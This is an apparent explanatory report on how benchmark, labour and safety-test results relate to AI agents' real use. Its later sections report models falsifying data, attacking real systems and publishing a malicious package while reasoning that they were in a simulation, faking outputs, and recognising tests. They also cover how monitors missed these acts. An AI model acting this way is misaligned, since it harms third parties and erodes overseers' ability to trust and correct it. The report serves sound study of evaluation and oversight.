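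These results also weaken the claim that reliability lags behind accuracy. From GPT-5.2 to GPT-6 Astra, average success rose by 12 points, while the share of tasks completed on all 20 tries rose by 35. On this kind of work, OpenAI's newer model improved mainly by becoming more consistent. The tasks resemble those in τ-bench, where Rabanser and colleagues had already found moderate gains in reliability, so the result may not carry over to open-ended tasks like those in GAIA. Even Claude Opus 5 failed at least once in 20 tries on more than half the tasks.

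Many failed runs ended normally, with no error message, after the agent had made valid changes to the records. A business would need to inspect the records to notice these failures.

An agent can also be consistent because it fails every time. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on analyses with several stages, gave 13 agents three tries at each task. On one class of tasks, 11 of the 13 agents did not have a single task where they got every decision right in all three tries. On tasks where the right decision was to stop, GPT-6 Astra's pass^3 equalled its pass@3, so it got each task right either every time or never, and retrying would not have helped with the tasks it failed.

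### Higher success rates mean shorter tasks

METR, a research organisation that tests how well AI models work on their own, measures reliability by task length, which is the time a skilled human takes rather than the time the agent runs. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which the model should succeed half the time. METR times people on over a hundred tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. It runs each agent six times per task and fits a curve that shows the agent's success rate falling as tasks get longer. The same curve also gives the 80% horizon.

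*tdko's shortform*, a forum post from the time, reports that GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. Raising the required success rate from 50% to 80% therefore made the horizon about five and a half times shorter. Extending the same type of curve would put GPT-5's 90% horizon at about 9 minutes and its 99% horizon at about 30 seconds. METR does not publish a 99% figure because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could change it greatly. The 90% and 99% figures here therefore only show how steep the curve is.

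A model's chance of success can vary widely between tasks as long as its 50% horizon. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If good discrimination identified the first group in advance, GPT-5's owner could trust it with those tasks.

Horizons have since grown quickly. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a forum post, puts the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, which METR added in February 2026, at about 12 hours, but warns against taking the number literally. METR has few very long tasks and often has to guess how long people would need for them. When it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) had already called its expanded set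 of tasks nearly saturated.

METR considers the trends in time horizons at 50% and 80% success very similar and expects the same pattern at higher success rates. A commenter in the online discussion *METR time horizons now 10x year* pointed out that the two horizons had diverged in recent models after long rising together. If that continues, the 50% horizon will increasingly overstate how much work people can hand to an agent without checking it.

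## AI capability scores compared with real work

In most experiments with repeated runs, a program decides whether an agent has succeeded, whereas at work a client, employer or colleague affected by the result decides. Such people have rejected most of the agent output that researchers have shown them. But the share they accept is rising fast, from 2.5% in October 2025 to 41.3% in November 2026 on one set of freelance projects.

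### Freelance projects

The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on 240 projects that professionals had already completed, including 3D models, floor plans, animated videos and data analysis. Most of the professionals came from the freelance platform Upwork. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, while the averages were 28.9 hours and $633. An agent receives the original brief and input files and has to produce the finished work.

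Three people compare each result with the professional's version. They decide by majority whether it meets the brief at least as well and whether a reasonable client would accept it. Mazeika and colleagues had first tried detailed checklists, but some work met every item and still fell short of professional standards.

Manus, the best of the first six agents, passed 2.5% of the projects, mostly cheap ones that made up 1.2% of the total value. The judges found poor quality in 46% of the agents' deliverables, missing parts in 36% and corrupted or unusable files in 18%. Some videos lasted eight seconds when the client had asked for eight minutes.

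Later scores come from the Center for AI Safety's July 2026 update, *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, and from the results table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. The project counts below are calculated from the percentages.

| Published | Best agent | Share accepted | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
| First half of 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
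| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

The rise is far too large to be chance, which would move the latest score by only about six points either way, but part of it came from better equipment. For the July tests, the Center for AI Safety gave each agent a computer with more than 30 professional programs and up to 24 hours per project. A second agent criticised the work, and the first revised it until the critic approved it or the money ran out. The newest gain looks more like progress in the model itself, because Anthropic lists the previous version, Fable 5.1, at only 17.9%.

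Mazeika and colleagues report that their judges agreed 94.4% of the time. Nearly every project failed, however, so judges could agree this often by chance. Two judges who each approved a random 2.5% of projects would agree 95% of the time. The figure is therefore little evidence of whether judges agree on which work is good enough. Such agreement matters much more now that agents pass two projects in five.

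Replacing human judges with an AI model would be cheaper, but the Center for AI Safety found that it inflated the scores. The Center tuned an automated judge to match human decisions on older models' work, then tested it on newer models. The automated judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, while people passed 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom that did not match its 3D model. A judge has to open the 3D file to notice the mismatch, and AI judges are weak at using 3D software. The automated judge still ranked the models nearly correctly, so it could help someone choose between models but not decide whether a model is good enough.

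A client also cares about cost. Suppose the client tries an agent first and hires a freelancer only if the agent's work is unacceptable. If the agent succeeds with probability *p*, a run costs *a*, checking costs *c* and the freelancer charges *h*, the expected cost is *a* + *c* + (1 − *p*)*h*. Trying the agent saves money only if

*a* + *c* < *p* × *h*

At the average price of $633, the right-hand side was $100 for Fable 5 in July, less than the testers' spending limit of $150 per project. For Fable 5.2 it is $261, which would leave the client $111 for checking if the limit were still $150. This calculation assumes that agents do equally well on cheap and expensive projects, which was not true of Manus. Checking may also take a client longer than it took the judges, who needed about 11 minutes on average but had a professional's finished version to compare with.

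The index leaves out projects that require talking to the client, working in a team or waiting months to see whether the work succeeded. It also uses past jobs, so no client was relying on the agent's version. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, looks at the live market. It finds that demand for freelance work is shifting and that AI-related projects have larger budgets and involve more hours. These findings are evidence of what clients ask for, but they do not show how often clients accept work that an agent did alone.

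### Code that passes tests and code that maintainers accept

SWE-bench Verified, for years a standard test of coding agents, consists of 500 real problems from 12 open-source projects. An agent writes a patch, and automated tests check whether it solves the problem. METR (2026) asked four maintainers of three of these projects whether they would accept such patches into their code. The maintainers reviewed 296 patches by five models released between mid-2024 and September 2025, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them.

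Reviewers can be inconsistent, so METR mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted years earlier. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR treated 68% as the best an agent could expect and divided the agents' acceptance rates by it. After this correction, the maintainers' scores were still 24 percentage points lower than the automatic scores, and about half of the patches that had passed the tests were not good enough to accept.

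The estimate of "about half" depends heavily on those 47 human patches. METR's uncorrected figures imply that the maintainers accepted roughly 37% of the AI patches that passed the tests. Because the human sample is small, the true acceptance rate for human patches could plausibly be between 54% and 80%. Adjusting the 37% for these rates gives a range of about 30% to just over 50% for the share of passing patches that fell short, which is a large gap even at the low end.

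Some rejected patches did not solve the problem or broke other code. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, which was a particular weakness of GPT-5. The experts who reviewed patches after the AI Cyber Challenge looked for errors, but a maintainer may also reject working code that would be hard to read and change in later years.

The comparison put the agents at an important disadvantage because they had a single attempt, while human programmers usually revise a patch after a reviewer comments on it. METR therefore does not claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code, and thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems. In the agents' favour, the maintainers ignored the usual requirement to write new tests.

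Automatic tests can also be too strict. OpenAI points out that programmers write such tests to check one particular change, so a test may reject a different solution that works equally well. METR checked for this by showing the maintainers patches that had failed, and found valid patches for only one of 27 problems. At least on SWE-bench Verified, the tests seem to wrongly accept many more patches than they wrongly reject.

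METR found weak signs that the automatic scores were rising 9.6 points a year faster than the maintainers' scores. The effect mostly disappeared when METR counted only models that had been the best of their time, so the study does not show that the gap is growing. The study also includes no models from 2026.

### Does AI make programmers faster?

An earlier METR trial found that experienced open-source developers worked more slowly when they used the AI tools of early 2025. This surprised METR and other experts because the best models of the time could solve 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified problems. The trial measured the time developers took to do the whole job, including time spent on AI output they could not use. METR now thinks the gap between passing tests and passing review makes the slowdown slightly less surprising.

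AI tools have changed a great deal since then. METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026) randomly assigned people to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Each person had eight working hours to speed up a program that trains a language model. People using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that took eight hours with Opus 4.6, making them 1.8 times as fast.

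The pilot compared two AI models and had no group working without AI, so its result cannot be compared with the slowdown found in early 2025. The task was also unusually easy to score, because everyone could see how long the program took to run. Still, the pilot suggests that changing the model can change a person's speed a lot, which makes the early-2025 result a poor guide to current tools.

### Tasks from one workplace

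Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, tested whether models could do its employees' jobs. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Epoch gave six models 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. According to Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, the best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of Epoch's requirements for its staff. Yet Epoch would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for changes.

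Meeting most of a task's requirements is much easier than meeting all of them. If a task had ten requirements and a model met each one 65% of the time, independently of the others, it would meet all ten about once in 74 attempts (0.65¹⁰). One mistake can also spoil an otherwise competent piece of work. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced nothing. It then presented these blanks as a key finding about the models' abilities.

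Epoch had removed one task from the set, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in a single try. Epoch now partly automates that task, which is a small example of a model entering regular use. Its removal helps explain why no model passed any of the remaining tasks. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that the newer models did not meet the standard either, including the two that lead Epoch's own index of AI capabilities. All of this evidence comes from one small employer whose staff set the tasks and the standard.

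### Two ways of checking benchmarks disagree

Few buyers can run a trial like Epoch's, so many rely on public leaderboards. These now include "economic" benchmarks, which imitate paid work, alongside academic ones. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, asked whether the economic benchmarks measure anything that general test scores do not. The data came from one leaderboard on 6 July 2026 and covered 12 benchmarks, four of them economic, and 421 configurations, each a model at a particular effort setting. The main tests used only the 96 configurations with scores on all 12 benchmarks.

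One test used factor analysis, which looks for a small number of hidden abilities that would explain why scores rise and fall together. If paid work needed a distinct ability, the four economic benchmarks should form their own group after correcting for release date. They did not, and a single general factor was enough. A second factor reached only 0.91 on a scale of how much variation it explains, below the threshold of 1.57 that random data can produce by chance.

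Zhu's other test hid one economic benchmark at a time and predicted it from the other eleven. A plain average of those scores explained 77% of the differences between models, and a version with three factors explained 81%. The typical error, measured in standard deviations, fell from 0.474 to 0.433, so the gain in squared error was

0.474² − 0.433² ≈ 0.037

with a 95% interval from 0.019 to 0.055. By this test, one general score does miss something.

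Zhu argues that the two results can both be right because, with 96 configurations, a small improvement in prediction is easier to detect than a new factor, which has to be large to stand out from noise. However, the improvement reversed when Zhu used prediction methods based on decision trees, although these fitted the data less well. The three factors also improved predictions of the eight other benchmarks, so the information missing from the general score is not specific to paid work.

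Release date and model size alone explained 46% of the differences in economic scores, which may be the more useful finding for a buyer. Comparing an old model with a new one mostly shows that models have improved, and Zhu recommends comparing models from the same period.

Both tests compare benchmarks with one another, as Zhu acknowledges, so neither establishes predictive validity. DARPA went further in 2005 and compared its selection scores with race results. Anthropic's table allows a rough check of this kind for current models. On AA-Briefcase, another test of office work, Claude Opus 5.5 is rated 1800 and Fable 5.2 is rated 1785, but Fable 5.2 passes almost twice as many freelance projects. GPT-6 Astra is rated only 1569, yet it does about as well on the projects as Opus 5.5. Four models are too few to reject the benchmark, but a buyer who relied on its ratings would have badly misjudged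 how well these models do freelance work.

*Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) collects 28 cases from fields such as medicine, education and law in which good scores did not lead to useful systems. One hospital program for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's checks, but in use it missed 67% of sepsis cases while raising alarms for 18% of patients. That program was not a language model, and many of the other cases are also old. Because the collection contains only failures, it shows how scores can mislead but not how often they do.

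### How quickly the evidence goes out of date

In February 2026, Bengio, Clare and colleagues published the second *International AI Safety Report*, with advice from experts nominated by more than 30 countries. They described AI performance as "jagged", meaning that systems did well on some hard tasks but failed at simpler ones, such as recovering from basic errors in long projects. They judged that agents could reliably do some programming tasks that take a person half an hour. They also warned that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which is a particular problem for tests of dangerous abilities.

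At that time, no agent had a published score above about 4% on the freelance projects. Nine months later, the best score was ten times as high, so anyone using the February report to judge what agents cannot do should check for newer results. "Jagged" still seems a fair description, because Fable 5.2 answers 74% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, an expert-level test, but fails most of the freelance projects.

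Some of the strongest evidence against a large gap between scores and use comes from programmers who have handed agents whole projects. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Jarred Sumner described how Claude, supervised by one engineer, translated Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, into Rust in 11 days. Bun had about 535,000 lines of code, whereas a typical human patch in METR's study changed about 17 lines.

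The port shows that an agent can do work on this scale with expert supervision. Measuring reliability would require comparing crashes and bugs before and after the switch, over a similar amount of use, because the port's speed doesn't measure it. Translating a program is also easier to check than most work, such as designing a logo, because the old version shows what the new one should do.

### Contest machines and AI models

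Stanley and Boss were prototypes, and engineers had to build different cars for public use. An AI model is often already the product when its developer publishes its scores. In the strictest sense, a win predicts real use only if the winning machine itself enters service. Anthropic sells Fable 5.2, so the model can meet that standard on the day of its release.

The tested system can still differ from the product. Anthropic's cybersecurity scores are for Claude Mythos 5.2, which security teams have to apply to use. When someone asks Fable 5.2 about cybersecurity, a less capable model often answers instead. On the freelance projects, the July results came from a model with a well-equipped computer, a long time limit and a second agent checking its work. A customer who types the same brief into a chat window uses the same model without that setup.

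Developers can also replace a model much faster than anyone could rebuild a car. The 39-point rise on the freelance projects took 13 months, while driverless taxis took about 13 years to arrive after Boss's win. For work like these projects, the gap between a good score and routine use may well close in months. Mayhem, which was also software, was an early sign of this, as the Pentagon hired its makers the year after it won.

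Hardware had little to do with how long driverless cars took to field. Waymo can replace the software across its fleet within weeks, but making that software safe enough still took years. A car cannot wait for its passenger to approve each turn, whereas clients can reject a bad floor plan before anyone builds from it, so an agent that draws floor plans may be worth using even if it fails more than half the time. The history of driverless cars is probably a better guide to agents whose mistakes do harm before anyone can check them, such as those that send payments or control equipment.

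The length of a job does not help clients much in deciding which work to check most carefully. The Center for AI Safety found that agents passed long freelance projects at least as often as short ones, whereas agents pass longer tasks less often in the coding work METR uses to estimate time horizons.

Fast replacement has a cost too, because a new model can bring new faults, as Waymo's school bus update did.

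A model with millions of users can complete thousands of runs in minutes, so it builds up exposure to real use much faster than a car does. However, someone has to notice the failures, and an agent's wrong change to a business record is much easier to miss than a car crash.

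## What safety tests show about behaviour in use

Before releasing a frontier model, a developer wants to know whether it can do something dangerous and whether it will behave well once millions of people use it. If a model breaks into a well-protected network even once, it has that dangerous ability, but a model that refuses to help an attacker once may still help the next time.

### Tests for dangerous abilities

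On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, reported that two OpenAI models had broken into Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI had spent five months building the network and, unlike in its earlier tests, had not planted a way in. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the test to hold for much longer.

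The result proves an ability under particular conditions, which Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists in detail.

| Condition of the test | What it leaves open about real attacks |
|---|---|
| Automated protection ran on the computers, but no person or AI system responded to the attack | Whether active defenders would notice the model and stop it |
| The models' safeguards against cyberattacks were off | How much an ordinary user could get the released model to do |
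| A setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended | Whether they would have got in from the intended starting point |
| The network was small, with no cloud services, real users or old equipment | Whether a typical company's network would be easier or harder |
| The models had one narrow goal | Whether they could go on to steal data or do lasting damage |

The lack of defenders may be the most important condition, because successful runs took a long time, with a median of 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra. How much defenders would have helped depends on the organisation. *Water sector passes, government sector fails* (Starks, 2026) describes an exercise in which human testers from the US cybersecurity agency got into two organisations. One, a water facility, quickly isolated them, but the other, a government organisation, did not act on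 its own security alerts.

Other conditions may have made the models look weaker than they are. AISI noted that better supporting software, a bigger budget or a person guiding the model could improve the results.

Twelve successes in 12 runs are compatible with a failure rate of up to 22%, by the exact version of the zero-failure formula. A failure rate that high would matter to a company selling a service, but hardly to an attacker who can try again for about $168, the median cost of a GPT-6.2 Astra run. AISI left out unfinished runs for GPT-6 Astra, which could also hide unreliability but doesn't weaken the evidence that the model can do the task.

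### How quickly a failure goes out of date

No driverless vehicle got farther than 7.4 miles in the desert race of March 2004, but five finished the 132-mile course 19 months later. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures were a similarly poor guide to what GPT-6 Astra could do. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that no model had completed the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network until April 2026.

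A test with a single pass-or-fail result makes progress look more sudden than it is. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 of 226 security challenges of varying difficulty (15%), and GPT-6 Astra solved 86 (38%). This is a large improvement, but much smaller than the jump from never to always succeeding on AISI's network. The Zero Energy results for GPT-5.6 Sol alone would not have shown how close it was to succeeding.

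OpenAI's rules allow for the fact that failing a test is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability. OpenAI rates a model's cyber ability as "Critical" if the model can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. Before Astra's release, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out this level because early results were so strong. It then tightened security around the model without waiting for proof. This puts the burden of proof on the claim that a model cannot do something, which is sensible when one more month or a better method might overturn that claim. OpenAI later rated Astra as Critical, and AISI considers its own results consistent with that rating.

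### Tests of good behaviour

Suppose a model gives no harmful answers in 1,000 test requests. By the rule of three, its true rate of harmful answers could be as high as 0.3%. At that rate, ten million similar requests would produce 30,000 harmful answers. To show that there would be no more than ten, a tester would need three million test requests without a harmful answer.

The less often a model misbehaves, the more runs a test needs to catch it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test by Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, in which models had an opportunity to falsify data. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100 runs, so even a small test would have caught it. GPT-6 Astra did so in 17 of 10,000 runs, and at that rate a test of 1,000 runs would have about an 18% chance of missing the behaviour.

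Running more trials doesn't help if the trials differ from real use in a way that matters. After earlier OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, OpenAI built a test with extremely hard hacking exercises and a tempting but forbidden target outside them. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on that target in 55.4% of runs, and GPT-6 Astra never did. AISI's simulation also used very hard hacking exercises, but made it look as if internet access had been left on by accident. GPT-6 Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs (12%) of that simulation, and in 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out the internet more explicitly.

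The same model therefore scored 0%, 0.4% or 12% on broadly the same kind of misbehaviour, depending on the setting and a few lines of instructions. OpenAI had warned that its own 0% result did not establish that Astra would respect every boundary.

### Forecasts that can be checked after release

Few safety tests have measured predictive validity, because developers seldom compare the scores with how the models later behave in use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, made this comparison for several of OpenAI's GPT-5 models. They took real conversations with an existing model, removed identifying details and cut each conversation off after a user message. The new model then wrote the next reply, and an AI grader checked it for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, they ran the same grader on real conversations with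 the new model and compared the rates.

When a kind of forbidden content became more or less common by a factor of at least 1.5 after a release, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time. Predictions based on OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts were right 54% of the time, little better than chance. The simulation's forecast rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the real ones.

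The method also did not clearly beat the simple assumption that each kind of misbehaviour would stay as common as before, which gave a better forecast for GPT-5.4 in 9 of the 20 categories. The simulation was more useful when rates changed a lot, which is when a developer most needs a warning. Its worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was of how often the model would use a web browser as a calculator while appearing to have searched for something. It predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues think most of their largest errors came from differences between the simulated and real software around the model, which engineers can reduce.

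This resembles DARPA's comparison of its qualifying scores with the 2005 race, except that OpenAI published the size of its errors. The method can't reliably detect rare disasters, because a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million.

### Tests that reached real systems

In September 2026 Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, about four cases in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during hacking exercises. The exercises came from Irregular, which also tested GPT-6 Astra. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to it. As is usual in such tests, the models ran without the cyber safeguards used in the public versions.

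The models did not all make the same mistake:

- **Claude Mythos 5** published a malicious package in a public software library, and 15 outside systems installed it. In its reasoning, the model repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation.
- **Claude Opus 4.7** recognised that its target was a real company. It assumed that the company was part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional target.
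- **An unreleased research model** checked its surroundings at length and wrongly concluded that it was in a copy of the whole internet. It stopped when it realised its error, but when Anthropic reran it from earlier points, it usually carried on attacking.
- **An early version of Claude Opus 4.6** broke into outside systems in January 2026. Anthropic found this case later and has not studied it as closely.

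In July, Anthropic described the first three cases as closer to operational failures, because the models appeared to have mistaken real targets for simulated ones. By September it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards concluding that they were in a simulation. When separate copies of Mythos 5 saw the same computer output without the preceding context, they were much more likely to judge that it came from a real system. Anthropic also edited the record to make the evidence that the system was real clearer. Mythos 5 then acknowledged more often that it might do real harm, but its actions hardly changed, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

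In these incidents, the idea that everything was a test served as a reason to behave worse, whereas evaluators usually worry that a model will behave better in a test than in use. A developer therefore can't dismiss bad behaviour because it happened in a simulation, since the model may also take the real world for a simulation. The incidents also show that an instruction is a poor way to keep a test separate from the real world. DARPA closed the desert to the public and had a crew with a stop switch follow each vehicle. Anthropic believes that proper isolation from the internet would have prevented its four incidents, but evaluators don't always intend to isolate the model. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate AISI test in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions after the institute had deliberately given it internet access.

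Anthropic's checks before release had found no sign of misbehaviour this severe. Anthropic had never tested its models on a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no permitted solution. When it built one afterwards, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. These rates are useful for comparing the models but are a poor guide to how often such behaviour would occur in use, because the software running the test actively tried to provoke bad behaviour. In every harmful run, the model also stated that at least part of its surroundings was fake, which was true this time.

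Imprecise tests may have contributed to the problem earlier. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with exercises that rewarded the model for accepting that a task was impossible. The version without these exercises did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs. Employees found that version much more usable, so Anthropic released it. Anthropic now considers leaving out the exercises a mistake, and a more precise test might have led it to choose differently.

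### Models that recognise tests

Stanley's builders knowingly adapted it to the race, for instance by leaving out the radar, and could describe what they had changed. The car itself did not respond to being in a race by driving differently, whereas a language model may pick up on signs of a test and change its behaviour without anyone having intended it.

Models are fairly good at spotting tests when someone asks them to. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 records, some from tests and some from real use. They measured how often a model rated a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing would score 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than their predecessors. Needham and colleagues (2025) reported scores of up to 0.83 on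 an older collection.

Ordinary safety tests may be easier to spot than those figures suggest. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify its own conversations, it labelled at least 98.9% of those from standard tests as tests, compared with only 5.38% of real conversations. Obvious features, such as exam-style questions, often gave the tests away.

Looking for models that mention being tested will miss many cases where a model recognises a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) found patterns in the internal activity of six open models that distinguished tests from ordinary use. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers to test questions contained no sign that it had recognised a test.

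Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work by Schoen and colleagues in which adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often models acted covertly. It also cites Knecht and colleagues, who found at most small effects in open reasoning models. According to *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026), Anthropic suppressed such thoughts in Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the model became more likely to misbehave in some cases. The effect probably depends on the model and the task, so a developer can't assume it is absent.

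Developers have several ways to correct for models recognising tests, all incomplete. One is to make tests more like real use. In the OpenAI simulation, GPT-5.2 showed signs of recognising a test about as rarely as in real conversations. The simulation worked less well for GPT-6 Astra, whose reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of simulated coding tasks, compared with 0.76% when earlier models did the original work.

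Another approach is to change the model's internal activity during a test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. They then adjusted its internal activity, which made it behave during a test as it did with real users. Outside testers often lack the access this requires. The adjustment is also harder to verify on a model whose normal behaviour is unknown.

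Testers can also exclude runs in which a model mentions being tested. OpenAI did this when it compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on 54,218 simulated coding tasks. Across all runs, Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and Sol received 73. Excluding the runs that mentioned a test made the gap slightly larger. This method misses any runs in which a model recognises a test without mentioning it.

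Evaluators sometimes decline to draw a conclusion. Apollo Research found mentions of being evaluated in Astra's reasoning in 41.1% of samples at one setting and 50.6% at the highest. Partly for that reason, Apollo did not regard the low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence in either direction. Heidari and colleagues mention another frontier model that an outside evaluator declined to assess. Withholding a conclusion avoids false reassurance, but the developer then has to base its decision on something else.

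### What developers and regulators do after release

Safety measures other than testing consist largely of limiting who can use a model, monitoring it in use and reporting what goes wrong. Companies and regulators do similar things with driverless cars.

| | Driverless cars | Frontier AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Limited start | Few cars, selected riders, chosen streets | Restricted use inside the company, or access for selected partners |
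| Monitoring | Records of miles and crashes, with remote helpers | Automated monitors that can alert staff or block an action |
| Reports | Mandatory injury crash reports and recall filings | Incident reports from developers and AISI, and an investigation by METR |
| Response to trouble | Recalls, and bans from some roads | New safeguards, and stricter limits for some users |

OpenAI first used GPT-6 Astra internally under restrictions. When it released the model, it extended its monitoring for misbehaviour to all outside use in which Astra operates tools, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). OpenAI also makes the model refuse more kinds of cyber requests from accounts it considers higher risk. ProPakistani's *GPT 5.5 Reportedly Ahead of Anthropic’s Hyped Up Mythos in Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reported that Anthropic gave only critical industry partners access to Claude Mythos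 Preview.

Waymo's staged rollout exposed its cars to steadily harder conditions, but an AI developer's staged release mostly limits who uses the model. Trusted partners are unlikely to use it to attack anyone, so a first stage without misuse is little evidence that later users won't misuse the model. That stage may still reveal mistakes the model makes on its own.

Failures are also harder to count than car crashes, because a monitor has to detect harm in a long record of text. Anthropic tested its monitors on the three incidents it had studied. One monitor, which reviewed records afterwards, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because the model's reasoning led it to treat everything as unreal. When Anthropic hid the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half. The cyber safeguards on a public model would have blocked all three incidents, and new monitors that can halt a run also caught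 the behaviour reliably. Since Anthropic built the new monitors in response to such incidents, their success here is weaker evidence that they will catch new kinds of failure.

Developers have one advantage over car companies in that they can search old records for a problem they have only just learned about. Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 test runs and found three incidents. Because Anthropic had selected runs in which a model could have reached the internet, dividing three by 141,006 doesn't show how often models with a real connection caused harm. The search missed a fourth incident, and Anthropic later widened it to about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

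Outside scrutiny of AI incidents also depends more on the developer's cooperation than scrutiny of self-driving car incidents does. The US car safety regulator could investigate Waymo in response to a media report, whereas METR is investigating the Claude incidents under an agreement with Anthropic that gives it wide access for an initial eight weeks. Governments can warn likely victims, as Britain's National Cyber Security Centre did when it told organisations to reassess their resilience after the Zero Energy results.

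### Harms that nobody can afford to learn from

Learning from use works for driverless taxis because most failures are small and happen one at a time, and the company can change the software afterwards. Some harms from AI could be too large for this approach. If a model helped someone cause a mass-casualty attack, the developer could learn from it only after many people had been killed or injured.

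A clean record in use also gives little assurance against such harms, because future users may differ from past ones, and an attacker looks for the rare request that works and can then repeat it. Tests before release and strong safeguards matter more for these harms, although the tests have all the weaknesses described above.

The best reply to this objection is that milder failures may come before serious ones. Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes, and California acted before anyone was hurt. Anthropic calls its incidents "valuable warning shots". But Anthropic had already described milder forms of the same reckless behaviour and biased reasoning in earlier reports on its models, and it still did not expect what Mythos 5 did.
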